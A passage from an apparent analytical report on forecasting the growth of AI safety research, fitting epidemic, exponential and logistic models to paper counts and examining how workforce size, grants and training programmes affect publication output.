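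| Field | $R_0$ | Training (years) | Active period (years) | Output exponent, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.37 |

Training periods of 1.4 to 5 years are plausible for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The $R_0$ values are harder to believe. Inflation and cosmic strings were rival theories about the early universe, with similar methods and some of the same authors, yet their fitted values differ by a factor of 25. The number of inflation authors grew almost linearly for more than 20 years. The model reproduces this with a pool that grows by 7% a year, but the contact rate then has little effect on the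 curve, so the data only weakly constrain inflation's $R_0$.

Bettencourt and colleagues describe all six fits as excellent, but they estimated up to nine quantities from smooth cumulative curves and report no formal comparison with a simpler model. A harder test is their forecast that nanotube research would begin to saturate over roughly the next decade. StatNano's count of nanotube articles barely rose in 2019, which is encouraging, although they forecast the number of authors, not papers.

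The last column of the table comes from a separate relationship between yearly papers and yearly new authors:

$$\text{new papers} = C \times (\text{new authors})^{\alpha}$$

An exponent of 1 means that papers and new authors increase in proportion. When the number of new authors doubles, papers increase 2.6-fold at quantum computing's exponent of 1.37 and 1.7-fold at prion research's exponent of 0.78. Quantum computing had an exponent of 1.00 until it was attracting about 1,000 new authors a year. Bettencourt and colleagues link the exponent's later rise to technical breakthroughs in the mid-1990s, and suggest that funding and media attention may also have contributed.

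They interpret an exponent above 1 as rising productivity per person, but output can also grow faster than the number of new authors because established authors keep writing papers. If 100 people join a field every year, all stay, and each writes one paper a year, output rises by 100 papers a year even though the number of new authors and productivity per person stay constant. Larger teams have the opposite effect, because they list more new authors on each paper.

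The exponent affects how much growth in the AI safety workforce one would infer from growth in its papers. If papers double in a year, the number of new authors grows by 66% with an exponent of 1.37 and by 143% with an exponent of 0.78.

### Spread between disciplines

Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009), in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, modelled a topic as an infection that spreads between disciplines. They tracked research on kinesin, a protein that moves along tiny fibres inside cells, across 4,021 papers from 1985 to 2007, in 171 subject categories. The topic began in biochemistry and cell biology and later spread to chemistry, physics and materials science.

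In the model, a discipline is more likely to pick up a topic from disciplines it often cites. In a version without an incubation period, the modelled number of active disciplines never differed from the real number by more than 9. The largest error rose to about 20 when every link between disciplines had the same weight. Existing connections between disciplines therefore help to explain where the topic went.

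The estimates of 4 and 15.5 years come from adding an incubation period to the model. They are the best fits under two different measures, not the shortest and longest delays that Kiss and colleagues observed. A period of 15.5 years best matched the number of active disciplines, with a largest error of 4.5 categories, but the model then identified which disciplines were active less accurately than it did with no incubation period. Those predictions were best with a period of 4 years, though the largest error in the number of active disciplines rose to about 15. A higher transmission rate can also offset a longer incubation period, so the data do not determine either one precisely.

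### Where the assumptions fail

The simplest epidemic models assume a fixed pool of potential entrants, but the pool for Feynman diagrams was growing quickly. The number of American physics graduate students doubled about every six years until the late 1960s, and physicists found uses for the diagrams in other subfields. Bettencourt and colleagues included new recruits in their model, which delays or removes the ceiling on growth. AI safety probably has a growing pool too, since it draws on the fast-growing field of machine learning.

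The standard equations also assume even mixing, in which every active author is equally likely to meet every potential entrant. The kinesin results are evidence that disciplines do not mix evenly. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur mapped co-authorship in eight fields and found that collaboration starts as a small, disconnected network and changes structure as a field develops. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write together, so mixing is uneven in AI safety too. Saturation in one community might therefore leave plenty of potential entrants in another.

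Contact rates also change over time. The Cold War cut off informal contact between American and Soviet physicists just before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists adopted them at a rate comparable to that in the other two countries only after long visits resumed in the mid-1950s. A single contact rate for 1952 to 1959 averages over this change. For quantum computing, the 2008 team got a good fit only by having the supply of potential entrants start in 1990. Kiss and colleagues used citation links from 2006 for the whole period from 1985, which assumes that disciplines were connected in the same way throughout.

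### What a model of AI safety would need

A count of papers alone cannot separate a large pool with slow recruitment from a small pool with fast recruitment. To fit an epidemic model to AI safety, researchers would need at least three series about people:

- The number of authors who publish their first AI safety paper each year, which measures entry directly.
- The field in which each new author worked before, which would help to estimate the pool and to separate students from established researchers who switched topics.
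- The year of each author's last AI safety paper, which gives the exit rate.

Knowing when each author first encountered the field would also help to measure the training period. Data on links between new and established authors would help to separate imitation from outside influence. News or funding would more likely explain the newcomers' arrival if most of them had no earlier contact with safety researchers.

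The main published counts of AI safety research are counts of papers, but some of the data needed to track researchers entering and leaving the field exists. The AI Safety Research Tracker provides a label for every paper, so someone could add author names and earlier publications. Roytburg and Miller's network already links papers to people, although they used it to study collaboration rather than entry or exit. A series based only on conference papers would still count some people as new when they had already published safety work on arXiv or a forum.

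Exits are the hardest to measure, because an author with no recent safety paper may have left or may be between papers. Some users of Feynman diagrams left the area and later came back. Many authors may also pass through quickly. Urbizagástegui Alvarado and Suárez, in *Epidemic Theory in the literature on Lotka's law*, found a high rate of transient authors in the literature on how many papers scientists write. Fast growth makes exits even harder to measure, because many authors arrived too recently to show how long they will stay.

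## Fitting growth curves to AI safety papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers three conferences, has the longest published yearly series for the narrow definition, but the series contains only seven complete years, 2019 to 2025. This section's fits and forecasts of safety papers are new calculations from published counts, not results the tracker's compilers reported.

### An exponential fit

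The simplest fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the counts:

$$\ln y = a + bt$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2019. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data, gives $a = 2.157$ and $b = 0.705$. The growth rate is $e^{0.705} - 1$, or about 102% a year. This is a little below the 109% from the first and last counts alone, because the line uses every year. If the gaps are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate is 72% to 139%.

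| Year | Safety papers | Line fitted to 2019–2025 | Line fitted to 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 2020 | 26 | 17 | 19 |
| 2021 | 31 | 35 | 32 |
| 2022 | 48 | 72 | 56 |
| 2023 | 101 | 145 | 96 |
| 2024 | 370 | 293 | 166 (forecast) |
| 2025 | 744 | 594 | 286 (forecast) |

The gaps look systematic. The first line is too high from 2021 to 2023 and too low in 2024 and 2025. Fitting a single growth rate to a series that sped up produces this pattern.

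The first line, extended to 2030, reaches about 20,100 safety papers. The number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew by 28.7% a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate they would accept about 43,200 papers in 2030, and safety papers would make up 47% of them. In 2032 the same trends would give 82,500 safety papers out of 71,500 accepted papers, which is impossible.

A different growth rate for the conferences hardly changes this result. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is growth of about 26% a year. At that rate, safety's share would be 52% in 2030 and would still pass 100% in 2032.

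The upward trend in safety's share must therefore end within about six years, and almost certainly much sooner, since other AI research will not disappear. Even if the share stopped rising, the number of safety papers could keep growing as fast as the conferences do.

### A forecast from 2023

The same kind of line, fitted to the data through 2023, shows growth of 72% a year. It fits those data fairly well, giving 96 papers for 2023 against an actual 101. But it predicts 286 papers for 2025, and the actual number was 744, or 2.6 times as many.

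The 2025 forecast looked precise but was badly wrong, though a forecaster who calculated the uncertainty properly would have been less surprised. With five annual data points and the usual assumptions about errors, the 95% prediction interval runs from 81 papers to 1,012. That range includes the true value, but it is too wide to use, since it also includes a fall below the 2023 count.

### Chance variation in small counts

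Some of the irregularity is chance. If papers are accepted independently at a steady underlying rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. That is 3 papers for a count of 9 and about 27 for a count of 744, so the relative uncertainty falls from 33% to 4%. A count of 9 is compatible with underlying rates from about 4 to 17. Average growth from 2019 to 2025 would be 138% a year at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one.

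An ordinary fit to the logarithms of the counts ignores this difference and gives 2019 as much weight as 2025. A Poisson regression, which fits the same exponential curve but gives larger counts more weight, puts growth at 126% a year instead of 102%. Bornmann and colleagues chose logarithms for science as a whole, partly because the method matters little when the curve explains nearly all the variation. That is reasonable with totals in the millions, but for AI safety the choice changes the estimate by 24 percentage points.

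Chance can't explain the jump in 2024, however. The line fitted to 2019–2023 predicted 166 papers for 2024, with a Poisson standard deviation of about 13, but the observed count was 370, almost 16 standard deviations higher. Even allowing for uncertainty in the line, the underlying growth rate must have changed, so Poisson variation accounts for only the smallest part of the forecasting error.

### Why the ceiling is unknown

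A logistic curve avoids impossible forecasts by adding a ceiling. It makes more sense to fit it to safety's share than to the number of papers, because a share cannot exceed 100%, whereas the conferences have no obvious maximum size. If $s$ is the share and $C$ is an assumed ceiling, logistic growth becomes a straight line after this transformation:

$$\ln\frac{s}{C-s} = a + bt$$

The next table shows the fits for ceilings of 20% and 100%. They include the tracker's partial data for 2026.

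| Year | Observed share | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 2028 | – | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| 2030 | – | 16.9% | 37.8% |

The two curves fit the data about equally well. The curve with the lower ceiling typically misses the observed share by 29%, and the one with the higher ceiling by 26%. Each year, both miss in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. But their values for 2030 differ by more than a factor of two.

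In the logistic equation, a ceiling has almost no effect on growth until a field gets close to it. In 2023, when the field's share was 1.5%, a ceiling of 20% would have reduced growth to 92% of its unrestricted rate, and a ceiling of 100% would have reduced it to 98%. That difference is too small to detect in counts that deviate from the curve by 25%. By 2026 the two rates are 58% and 92%, so nearly all the information about the ceiling comes from the last few years.

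In principle this could be enough. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, notes that three points would determine an S-curve if they contained no error. For shares $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ in three evenly spaced years, the ceiling of the logistic curve through them is

$$C = \frac{y_1^2(y_0+y_2) - 2y_0y_1y_2}{y_1^2 - y_0y_2}$$

The shares for 2024, 2025 and 2026 (4.155%, 6.074% and 8.340%) give a ceiling of 17.9%. But the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 36.9 and 34.7, so a small error in any of the shares changes the ceiling a lot. If the conferences had accepted 27 more safety papers in 2025 (one Poisson standard deviation), the ceiling would be 12%, which safety's share could reach within a few years. With 27 fewer, the percentage growth rate would have risen slightly in 2026, and no logistic curve with a positive ceiling would pass through the three points.

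### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty of these fits by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the error in the data points and the fraction of the curve they covered. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives much the same rule but with 95% confidence.

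The AI safety data fail both conditions. The typical gaps of 26% to 29% are well above 10%. The 2026 share of 8.3% is less than half of a 20% ceiling and about a twelfth of a 100% ceiling. The rule is also somewhat circular here, because a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the curve. The simulated data came from logistic curves, so the rule does not account for the risk that the field grows in some other way.

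Modis also warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve too early, which makes their ceilings too low. He compensates by trying several weightings of the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He defends it by saying the error was within the expected range. That is fair, but it also means the range is wide even for an experienced forecaster with decades of data.

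The AI safety shares don't show this bias clearly. Over all eight years, the fit improves slightly as the assumed ceiling rises and is marginally best with no ceiling. Using only the last three years gives a ceiling of 18%. The estimate depends on the years used, mainly because of the jump in 2024.

Other topics give a rough idea of how high safety's share of papers might go. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* tracked topics at five conferences, three of which are also in the tracker. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 (1.5% of all papers at those conferences) to 757 in 2023 (6.2%), 1,696 in 2024 (11.8%) and 2,101 in 2025 (10.6%), with shares calculated from the paper's totals. Their share levelled off soon after reaching about the level where safety is now. But the share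 of papers with "language model" among their keywords kept rising past that level and reached 19% in 2025. Neither case sets a limit for safety research, which also overlaps heavily with research on language models.

### Saturation or the aftermath of a jump

Safety's share rose 2.7-fold in 2024, 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. This slowdown could be early saturation, since a logistic curve grows by a smaller multiple each year as it nears its ceiling, or it could be a one-time jump followed by a return to the earlier growth rate.

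The earlier growth rate supports the second explanation. The share grew by an average of 46% a year from 2019 to 2023, or 29% a year counting from 2020, when the count is more reliable. The share grew by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, so growth has slowed only compared with 2024. The drop from 46% to 37% is less than one standard error and could be due to chance.

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Suppose the share grows at a constant rate but also rises by some extra factor in 2024. The best fit has growth of 40% a year and an extra 2.1-fold jump:

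| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| One-jump model | 1.5% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The model with a jump has a typical error of 13% over all eight years, about half that of the logistic curves. The jump adds two parameters, its date and its size. Even after the penalty for these, the model's Bayesian information criterion is 5.5 points better than that of plain exponential growth, which corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1. The true odds are lower because there are only eight observations and the date was chosen after looking at the data.

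In Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, safety's share followed a similar sequence. It grew by about 45% a year from 2020 to 2023, then 2.7-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, so growth was faster after the jump than before it. This only partly confirms the pattern, because many of the papers are the same. The literature on safety cases also suggests a break. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* covers 112 such studies, whose yearly number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and then rose sharply from 2024.

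Sudden jumps in the number of papers on a topic are common in AI research. The number of "language model" papers in the *Topical Phase Transitions* data stayed under 340 a year through 2022, then reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew smoothly over the same period. A smooth curve can therefore fit one topic adequately but be useless for another at the same conferences.

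The evidence favours a jump over saturation, but a jump could also have brought safety's share closer to a ceiling. Another two or three years of data would help show whether growth is levelling off. If the share keeps growing by about 40% a year, it will pass 16% in 2028, whereas the logistic curve with a 20% ceiling predicts 13%. A second jump or a change in the conferences could make this comparison unreliable.

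### Breaks and a changing field

Like segmented growth, the one-jump model doesn't predict when the next break will come, and researchers have had limited success in predicting jumps. *Topical Phase Transitions* defined an early-warning signal using publication patterns from 2017 to 2021, then tested it on the topics that surged from 2023 to 2025. The signal caught 63% of the surges, but only 27% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would have been correct 13.5% of the time.

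Modis says a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the period covered by the data. He told marketers who worried about a rival's new product that rivals had launched new products throughout the period, so the curve already allowed for them. On this view, a forecaster has to decide whether the 2024 jump was a normal event for AI safety, but one jump in eight years is too few to tell. If similar jumps happen every few years, the long-run average growth of the share, about 60% a year including the jump, is the better guide and leads to a share of 54% in 2030. If the 2024 jump was a single event, growth of 40% a year leads to 32%.

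Modis also requires that the thing being counted keep a stable identity. He argues that an S-curve suits the Soviet Union better than the United States, because the Soviet Union began at a definite moment and stayed isolated, while the United States kept absorbing new people and cultures. AI safety is closer to the American case. ETO calls it "young, quickly evolving, and poorly defined", and the mix of topics at the conferences has shifted since 2020.

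A change in the mix of topics can alter a field's growth rate even when each topic grows at a constant rate. Suppose a field has one topic with 90 papers growing by 20% a year and another with 10 papers growing by 150%. Together they grow by 33% in the first year. After three years, each topic has about 156 papers, and the field grows by 85% in the following year. A chart of the whole field would therefore show growth accelerating. If the fast-growing topic then slowed, the field's growth would slow too, and anyone fitting a logistic curve to the total would mistake that topic's ceiling for the field's.

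### Growth laws for computer science preprints

A longer series of more frequent counts helps, but it doesn't settle which growth model is right. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding promising papers. An appendix compares four ways of forecasting the number of new computer science preprints on arXiv, using 82 monthly counts from January 2020 to October 2026. The counts include each paper only in its main subject area.

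Submissions grew by an average of 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and 25.2% in 2023–2025. From January to October 2026, there were 156,364 submissions, up 36.5% from 114,533 in the same months of 2025. Chen and colleagues chose January 2023 as a descriptive boundary and didn't search for the date that maximized the apparent acceleration. They say the estimates don't identify an effect of AI, and changes in preprint rules and writing tools complicate any explanation of the rise.

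The estimated size of the 2023 break depends on which earlier years are included. When Chen and colleagues used all data since 2010, growth was 22.7% a year before 2023 and 29.5% after, a rise of about a third in the growth rate. If the comparison starts in 2020 instead, the growth rate more than doubles, because growth was unusually slow in the early 2020s.

They tested each forecasting method by fitting it only to the months before each of five dates between October 2023 and October 2025, then predicting the next twelve months. The error is the sum of all the misses as a percentage of the total number of papers.

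| Method | Forecast error over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth with a break in January 2023 | 8.5% |
| Exponential growth that gradually slows | 9.9% |
| Linear growth | 17.4% |
| Repeat the last twelve months | 21.4% |

All but the last method add a yearly seasonal pattern. Both exponential methods did much better than linear growth, but the difference between the two exponential methods is small. The twelve-month test periods also overlap, so the 60 predictions per method contain less information than 60 independent ones.

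The methods' forecasts differ more over longer periods. The best method forecasts about 498,000 new computer science preprints in 2030 and 1.74 million in 2035. The three methods that include growth give forecasts from 240,000 to 724,000 for 2030, a threefold range, and from 339,000 to 1.74 million for 2035, a fivefold range. Chen and colleagues say their one-year tests do not validate a nine-year forecast.

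AI safety has far less data. Each conference provides one count per year, and only the most recent counts are large enough to be precise. Classifying arXiv preprints would give a monthly series and make it possible to date changes in growth more accurately. It would not reveal a ceiling any sooner, because the extra observations would cover the same part of the curve.

### The case for short-range extrapolation

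Despite these problems, extrapolation has given better forecasts than assuming no growth. The next table shows forecasts of the number of safety papers each year, based on the counts available a year earlier. One method extends a line through the logarithms of the counts. Another multiplies the latest count by the average growth factor since 2019.

| Year | Observed | Extended line | Latest count × average growth | No growth |
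|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 89 | 84 | 48 |
| 2024 | 370 | 166 | 185 | 101 |
| 2025 | 744 | 488 | 778 | 370 |

Both extrapolations beat the no-growth forecast every year, but neither predicted the jump in 2024. The method that starts from the latest count missed the 2025 figure by 5%, while the line was still 34% too low because the early years pulled its forecast down. Starting from the latest count won't reliably be more accurate, since an unusually high or low count carries straight into the next forecast.

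For 2026, a line through the logarithms of the 2019–2025 shares was this time more accurate than multiplying the 2025 share by its average growth. The line predicts 8.3%, which matches the observed share, while the multiplication gives 9.9%. The match was partly luck, because the line gave 5.2% for 2025, below the actual 6.1%, and slower growth in 2026 cancelled that error.

The models' forecasts are fairly close for next year but far apart for 2030. The forecasts of safety's share in 2027 are 10.4% with a ceiling of 20%, 11.7% with one past jump, 12.6% with a ceiling of 100% and 13.3% with plain exponential growth. The highest is 1.3 times the lowest, whereas the forecasts for 2030 range from 17% to 54%. Conference organisers who need to recruit reviewers for next year could use such a forecast without deciding which model is right, but they would still need to allow for another year like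 2024, when every method was wrong by half or more.

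## Researchers, grants and the number of papers

The number of AI safety papers depends on how many people write them, how much each person writes and how large the teams are. Suppose $A$ people publish at least one AI safety paper in a year, each of them appears on $k$ papers on average, and the average paper has $m$ authors. The number of papers is then

$$P = \frac{A\,k}{m}$$

The numerator is the total number of author credits, and each paper uses $m$ of them. For example, a hypothetical field with 300 authors, two papers per author each year and four authors per paper produces 150 papers a year. If the number of authors doubles, output doubles to 300, but if teams also grow from four people to six, output rises only to 200.

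The equation implies that any growth in the number of papers that doesn't come from new authors must come from more papers per author or smaller teams. But the equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why a count rose.

### The number of people at AI safety organisations

Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety workforce had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

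McAleese found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety at each one. His list of technical safety organisations has 70 entries and runs to September 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year. One reader thought the last points looked like the start of an S-curve, and McAleese replied that the data for 2025 were incomplete.

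The method counts people at known safety organisations, so it misses those who do similar work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it left out many academics and Chinese groups, and estimated that the centre had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Some other numbers are probably too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs did relevant governance work. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

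The list also has only one staff number per organisation, with no earlier figures. For the organisations that existed in 2022, these numbers add up to about 400 technical FTEs, compared with the original figure of 300. A rise from 400 to 620 in 2025 is about 1.5-fold rather than twofold. The figure of 400 is too high if the organisations have grown since 2022, but the original 300 probably left some organisations out.

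Either way, the workforce grew much more slowly than the number of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the tracker's annual count of conference safety papers rose from 48 to 744, or 15.5-fold. If technical staff on McAleese's list had written all of these papers, the ratio $k/m$ would have had to rise almost eightfold in three years. AI tools may have raised output per author, but a change that large isn't plausible. FTEs can also understate the number of authors, since three people who each spend a third of their time on safety are one FTE but can be three authors.

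Non-technical staff don't explain the gap either. Their number rose fivefold, and the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. But most of this group's work appears outside the tracker, and only 26 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers are about policy and governance.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

The tracker's compilers also searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of these groups.

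| | Safety papers searched | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 | 804 |
| Growth multiple | 106 | 30 | 201 |

Papers without a link account for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85%. The share with a link fell from 56% to 16%. The 56% is unreliable because it is based on only nine papers, but the compilers' rounded totals imply that about a third of all the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, twice the share in 2026.

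The number of papers with a link also grew much faster than the safety workforce, so outsiders don't explain the whole gap. At McAleese's rate of 21% a year, technical staff would have grown less than fourfold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of these papers grew 30-fold. Even if there had been 12 such papers in 2019 instead of five, the increase would have been more than 12-fold.

Part of the explanation is that a linked paper can have mostly outside authors. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but is listed as an affiliation on 107. A university researcher with a safety grant also counts as linked without being on McAleese's list. Two organisations led more papers than Google DeepMind. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme, led 48, and Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, led 46. Mila's figure is probably inflated, since the compilers say their method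 sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

The search covered first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgements, and the compilers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share from 16% to only about 17%.

The choice of organisations is a bigger limitation. A university group that has worked on alignment for years counts as outside if it isn't on the list. So does someone who learned the subject on a safety fellowship and then moved to a university, unless a paper mentions the fellowship. The safety community's published work could also have inspired many of the outside papers, and affiliations wouldn't show this. The 85% therefore measures growth without a recorded link to the safety organisations, some of which might not have happened without them.

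If outsiders are also more likely than the safety organisations to submit their work to conferences, the tracker overstates how much outsiders contributed to the field's growth.

### From a funding call to a paper

Funding affects the number of papers only after a delay. A funder calls for proposals, researchers apply, the funder chooses among them, and the winners hire a team, do the research and submit it for review.

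The UK's largest recent programme, the Alignment Project, issued its call on 30 July 2025 (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). It made its first awards almost seven months later, on 20 February 2026 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

American public funding can be slower. The think tank IFP reports that researchers wait months and sometimes years for answers to federal grant applications. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. But Granted AI, a commercial site about grants, describes plans for a forum run jointly by the NSF and two other American government bodies that would make decisions in weeks.

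An existing team can start work as soon as it receives a grant, but a professor who wants a new doctoral student may have to wait for the next admissions round. The student then needs time to learn the subject and produce a result, and peer review adds several months. A student hired with a grant from February 2026 might therefore publish a first conference paper in 2027 or 2028.

These delays rule out some explanations for the jump in safety papers in 2024. Many of those papers reported work from 2023, so the NSF's call came too late to affect them much. The largest known rise in philanthropic grants came even later. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, raised its giving for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most papers funded by the 2025 grants should appear from 2026 onwards.

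A shortage of grantmakers can also delay funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year.

One commenter doubted this, arguing that five established organisations could each absorb another $10 million immediately. The post's author replied that some organisations want a wider range of funders, some extra spending would do good but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and staff cannot keep reassessing every organisation. On this account, the delay is partly a choice, because a funder with a lower standard could spend the money sooner.

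### What an additional grant adds

It is hard to measure how much a grant increases output, because funders try to choose productive researchers. Winners would probably publish more than rejected applicants even without the money. The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which keeps records of both groups.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicants, it used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on differences in funding unrelated to quality. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that the researchers would have published about 14 papers without it.

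Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect was small because researchers can get money from competing funders. If rejected applicants find other grants, comparing winners with losers mostly compares researchers funded by one source with researchers funded by another. The benefit to science as a whole could be larger than one paper, because winners who don't need those other grants leave them for somebody else.

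The estimate also covers only the applicants' own publications. NIH grants pay trainees and other staff as well, and the grants' largest effects on output come through papers that don't include the grant holder as an author.

If AI safety grants had the same effect per dollar, the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 would add about 92 papers over five years, or 18 a year. This is only an illustration, and the true number is probably higher. Far fewer funders specialise in AI safety than in medicine, so a rejected applicant has fewer other sources of money for the same research. Machine learning researchers can often find support for work on other topics, so a safety grant may add a safety paper without adding to the researcher's total output.

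Larger grants don't reliably mean more influential research either. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that Canadian researchers with larger public grants had more scientific impact, but grant size explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers. Even this weak relationship may not be causal, since better researchers can win larger grants.

### The cost of changing topic

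A funder that wants more safety papers can try to get established researchers to switch topics. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes his study of NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as therapy for opioid abuse. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer to the announced subject, but both effects faded after four to five years.

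Myers also estimated the cost of switching from which competitions scientists chose to enter. If a scientist enters a competition close to her past work instead of a more generous one that is further away, the extra money was not enough to make the larger change worthwhile to her. From many such decisions, he estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change her research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data.

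An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year. The two estimates use different units, so they don't show whether the cost rose or fell.

A grant's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected applications much more than the size of the award did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). But the published study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), found that targeted grants may still be worth their higher cost because they attract more productive scientists.

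Switching topics is probably easier in machine learning than in biomedicine. A biologist may need new equipment and years of training, while a researcher who moves from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots can keep much of the same software. The tracker's 804 unlinked papers in 2026 are some evidence that many researchers can switch without a grant from a safety funder.

If researchers prefer small changes, unfunded growth should go mainly to safety topics that resemble ordinary machine learning. The tracker's totals fit this prediction, with 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 298 on adversarial robustness, but only 9 on control and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem). The last two topics are also newer, and papers on them more often appear outside conferences, so the preference for small changes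 may not be the main reason. Still, funders who want more work on neglected topics may have to pay for it, while interpretability could keep growing without their money.

### Training and new posts

Training grants can increase the number of authors as well as the output of existing ones. In a second study of the NIH, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren used regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off. A postdoctoral fellowship led to about one more publication over five years, an increase of 20%.

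The absolute effect is about the same as for the standard research grant, but the percentage effect is almost three times as high because junior researchers publish less. A fellowship for one junior researcher normally costs much less than $1.7 million, so it adds more papers per dollar.

The benefits can last beyond five years if people stay in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* examined people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning a standard NIH research grant, a sign of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. The additional grant winners could then train students.

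MATS is the best-known example in AI safety. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, which was then a side project by a few students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

That percentage doesn't measure the programme's effect, because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people who pass such a strict selection might have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. If 80% of those accepted and 60% of those narrowly rejected went on to work in the field, the programme would have added about 20 full-time workers for every 100 places, not 80.

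Training has only a temporary effect on output if graduates leave the field because they can't find jobs. Long-term posts keep people in the field, so a new professor may publish papers for decades and also recruit students. These benefits are easy to miss in a five-year study because they are slow and hard to measure.

There is also a case for small grants to new organisations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) points out that large grants to established organisations are possible only because somebody gave them small grants first. MATS is an example, but an unusually successful one. The average return on early grants also depends on the projects that failed, which leave few papers to count.

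### The main funders in 2026

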